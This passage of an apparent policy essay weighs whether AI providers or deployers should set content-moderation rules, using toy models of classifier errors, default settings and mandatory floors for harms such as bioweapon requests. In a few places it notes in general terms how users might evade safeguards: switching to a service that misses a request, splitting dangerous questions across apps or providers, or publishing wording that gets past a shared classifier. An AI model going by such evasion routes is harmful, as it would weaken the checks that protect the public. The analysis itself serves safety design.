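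If the reading list moved the chance only to 7% or 15%, the company would never send an alert, even though the provider would always want one. Xu proves that handing over the decision helps only if the provider and the company would agree once they had the same information. Requiring a person to make every final decision can therefore make some decisions worse than if the algorithm had made them.

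Deployers also often have to investigate before they know the relevant facts. Nobody at the homework company knows what the class is reading until somebody checks. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, show why it can help to give a decision to somebody who is unsure. In their simplest example, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. Suppose finding out the truth is worth the effort only if the expected gain is more than 0.2. Somebody who is 60% sure would investigate, because they expect to gain 0.4, but somebody who is already 90% sure would expect to gain only 0.1 and wouldn't.

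A teacher tired of false alarms may be sure that the next one is false too, so the company might do better to send some alerts to a counsellor who hasn't seen the others.

### Harm that nobody can undo

When harm is mild or reversible, deployers that set their own rules can learn from each other. If 200 companies try different rules for insults, the worst rules will upset some people, but the companies that chose those rules can copy better ones from the others.

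That kind of learning isn't an option with biological attacks. Suppose 200 apps use a model that could help someone carry one out, and each app has a 99% chance of blocking the request. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 200 block it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and an attacker needs only one to fail. A single provider-level block with a 90% chance of working would be far safer, even though each app's block is more reliable.

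Companies that make genetic material to order show how voluntary screening can fail. Federal law doesn't require American companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people may want to carry out such an attack, and that those who do may lack the patience for months of work. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because even if the motive is very rare, one person acting on it is enough. That seems right for harm on this scale, but it is a weak argument for controlling lesser harms in the same way.

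If missing a dangerous request is a million times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a provider that minimizes expected harm will refuse any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Nearly everyone it refuses will be innocent, and many of them will be biologists. The stricter the block, the more important it is to have a workable exception for verified laboratories.

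### Patterns that no single deployer can see

A user could also spread a dangerous project across several apps. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning something harmful, and those users are four times as likely as others to ask a certain kind of question. If a deployer sees a user ask one such question, the chance that the user is planning harm is about 0.4%, far too low to justify a ban.

If the same person asks one such question on each of five apps, and the provider can connect them, each question multiplies the odds of a harmful plan by four, which brings the chance to about 51%. This treats the questions as independent, which probably exaggerates the danger, since a chemistry student might ask all five. The provider would still have a good reason to look more closely, but none of the five deployers would.

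In this case, the provider is better placed than the deployers both to detect the harm and to act on it. If it only warned the deployers and let them decide, each would receive an accusation it couldn't check, based on what its user had done elsewhere, and a ban by one would leave the other four apps open to that user.

The provider first has to recognise that the five users are the same person. Safety identifiers might reveal this by accident. If two deployers hash the same email address in the same way, they get the same code, but if they hash their own user numbers, the codes won't match. Someone who used a different address for each app, or split the questions between providers, would escape notice.

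Identifying users more reliably would close some of these gaps, but it would also let a provider track our pupil across her homework app, a game and a mental health chatbot. Such tracking may be justified to prevent an epidemic, but it is hard to justify for catching insults.

### Deployers that never choose

Leaving enforcement to deployers does little good if they don't act on the warnings they receive. This is a serious weakness, since many lack the staff or the motive to act. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Wang takes this as a reason to give deployers more authority, but it could equally mean that many of them would struggle to use it.

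In the example with two services, suppose the school never writes a rule and so allows everything. Its costs rise from 700 to 2,700. If each missed threat also does 5 units of harm to outsiders, the school's costs rise to 4,200. Local choice would then cost 6,000 in total, compared with 3,500 for blocking everywhere.

A provider can protect people from this kind of neglect if it blocks by default and lets any deployer change the setting. A school that does nothing then gets the rule it needs, and the novelists' forum can switch the block off.

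The drawback of a strict default is that the forum may also neglect to change it. Not counting harm to outsiders, the forum ends up 2,500 worse off with the strict default on than if it allowed everything, slightly more than the 2,000 the school loses with the default off. If both were equally likely to neglect the setting, the lenient default would do less damage.

But the school is probably more likely than the forum to leave a wrong default in place. Novelists whose drafts are blocked will complain within the hour, whereas the school may never hear about a threat it missed. Harm to outsiders also strengthens the case for the strict default. With *e* at 5, the wrong default causes a loss of 3,500 at the school and only 1,000 at the forum.

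A strict default makes less sense when blocking is the wrong response, as it would be for our pupil. The equivalent default in her case would be for the app to show a helpline number until the company sets up something better.

### One classifier behind every service

Deployers who make separate decisions can still make the same mistake when they rely on the same scores. Most of the Android apps in the study mentioned earlier used OpenAI's models. If their developers all used OpenAI's moderation scores too, a threat that scored 0.01 would get past nearly every app, even if each developer chose a different threshold.

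Whether sharing a classifier makes people less safe depends on who its mistakes harm. Suppose three services each wrongly block 2% of harmless users. If they share a classifier and treat its scores alike, the same 2% lose access to all three. If their classifiers make independent mistakes, a user blocked by one service can usually use another, and the chance of losing all three is 0.02³, or one in 125,000.

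When services use independent classifiers, an attacker whose request is blocked by one service can try another. Suppose three services each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they share a classifier, a request blocked on one is blocked on all, so 10% succeed. If their classifiers miss requests independently, the chance that at least one service misses a given request is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

This favours a common classifier for harms where one successful misuse is a disaster, and a variety of classifiers where the greater danger is blocking innocent people. But a common classifier is also a tempting target, because anyone who finds wording that gets past it can publish that wording, which will then work everywhere until the provider fixes the classifier.

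Adding a second, different check helps with both problems if the checks run in sequence. If the provider's classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and the deployer's independent one also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. The deployer gains much less if it buys its second score from the same provider. Real classifiers won't be fully independent either, since many miss the same kinds of veiled hatred.

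### A floor with choices above it

The conditions above suggest requiring a minimum level of enforcement for some harms and letting each deployer decide about the rest. Suppose the classifier now flags 200 of the 1,000 posts on each site as especially suspicious. Of these, 60% are real threats, compared with 22.5% of the other 800. The school will still block everything, and the forum will still allow everything because even 60% is below its 80% threshold.

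A floor that blocked the 200 suspicious posts on both sites would stop 120 threats on the forum but also block 80 harmless drafts there, a loss of 320. The forum could still allow the other 800 posts. The table compares total losses for different amounts of harm to outsiders, assuming no users move between the sites.

| Harm to outsiders per missed threat (*e*) | Each service chooses | Floor plus local choice | Block everywhere |
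|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| 15 | 5,500 | 3,900 | 3,500 |

The floor is the best of these arrangements when *e* is between about 1.7 and 12.8. When *e* is lower, the floor annoys novelists for too little benefit, and when *e* is higher, even the less suspicious posts are too dangerous to allow.

Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, already works somewhat like this, as Xu describes. An algorithm scores reports of possible child mistreatment. If a score is above certain thresholds, the system automatically accepts the report for further attention. Otherwise, a social worker considers the score along with other information and decides. The automatic step there leads to more attention from people, whereas a mandatory floor on an AI service usually ends the matter, which makes the floor's mistakes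 harder to correct.

Economic theory gives the mixed design some support. *Tobin Meets Oates* considers people who care that everyone gets at least a certain amount of a public service. Over a relevant range of such preferences, a common minimum with optional local additions is more efficient than any other system the paper analyses. People may well feel the same about children's safety online and want every child to have some protection, whichever app their school bought.

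Dessein, however, found that a manager who keeps a veto over a subordinate's decisions usually does worse than one who gives up control entirely, unless their aims conflict extremely. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, shows that this result fails in another reasonable model. A mandatory floor also differs from a veto over individual decisions, because the deployer knows in advance what it can't allow and can decide everything else freely.

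In the strictness example, such a line can reduce the average cost. Suppose nobody may choose a level below 11. This floor is too strict for an app whose right level is 10, but it also stops a company whose right level is 11 from choosing 10. The average cost falls from 1 to about 0.87. If the company wants to be 2 points too lenient, a floor of 12 reduces the average cost from 4 to about 2.9. A well-placed floor helps more when the deployer's aims differ more from the public's.

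A badly placed floor can do harm. If it were 18, most apps' rules would be much too strict. A floor could also make deployers complacent, as in the supply-chain model where one company did less because the other had to do more. It therefore makes sense to reserve the floor for content that few deployers have a good reason to allow and whose harms are grave or reach far beyond the service. Known images of child abuse meet all these conditions, but violent language doesn't, because novelists need it.

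### Who should set the floor?

Providers set most of the existing floors themselves. They understand their models and can update a block overnight, but they also have commercial interests. Anthropic, for example, blocks help with building competing models. Wang adds that AI developers' score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, which makes it harder to trust them with more power.

A floor that a provider sets voluntarily may not last, either. Amodei says that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its classifiers even though everyone would be safer if all kept theirs. Displacement can also happen between providers. If one blocks a request that another allows, the attacker can switch, just as people moved from the school board to the novelists'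 forum.

A government can bind all the providers in its territory, but it may act slowly and know too little, as Amodei concedes even though he wants regulation. The legal minimum might also be narrow. His company's draft bill would let the government block AI models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). That may be a sensible limit on the power to stop a whole model, but it would be far too high a threshold for blocking individual requests, since it would not cover a threat to one family.

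Oates would assign each public service to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the people who benefit from it and the people who pay for it. For AI services, the equivalent would be the smallest body that answers to everyone the harm can reach. A forum can decide how rude its members may be to each other. A school district is a better choice than an app's operator for handling threats between pupils, because the victim may go to the same school without using the app. Biological weapons could harm people in any country, so even a national government is too small. Amodei thinks they may be one of the few areas where rival powers could agree on limits.

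A public body could define which harms the floor covers and how many mistakes are tolerable, and leave the provider to write and run the classifier. Somebody independent would then have to test the classifier. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, already proposes that developers engage at least one qualified outside evaluator, who would publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The same evaluator could measure how often the floor blocks harmless requests, a figure customers rarely get.

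Anyone the floor wrongly blocks also needs a way to appeal. Sending them back to the deployer isn't enough, because the deployer can't overrule the floor.
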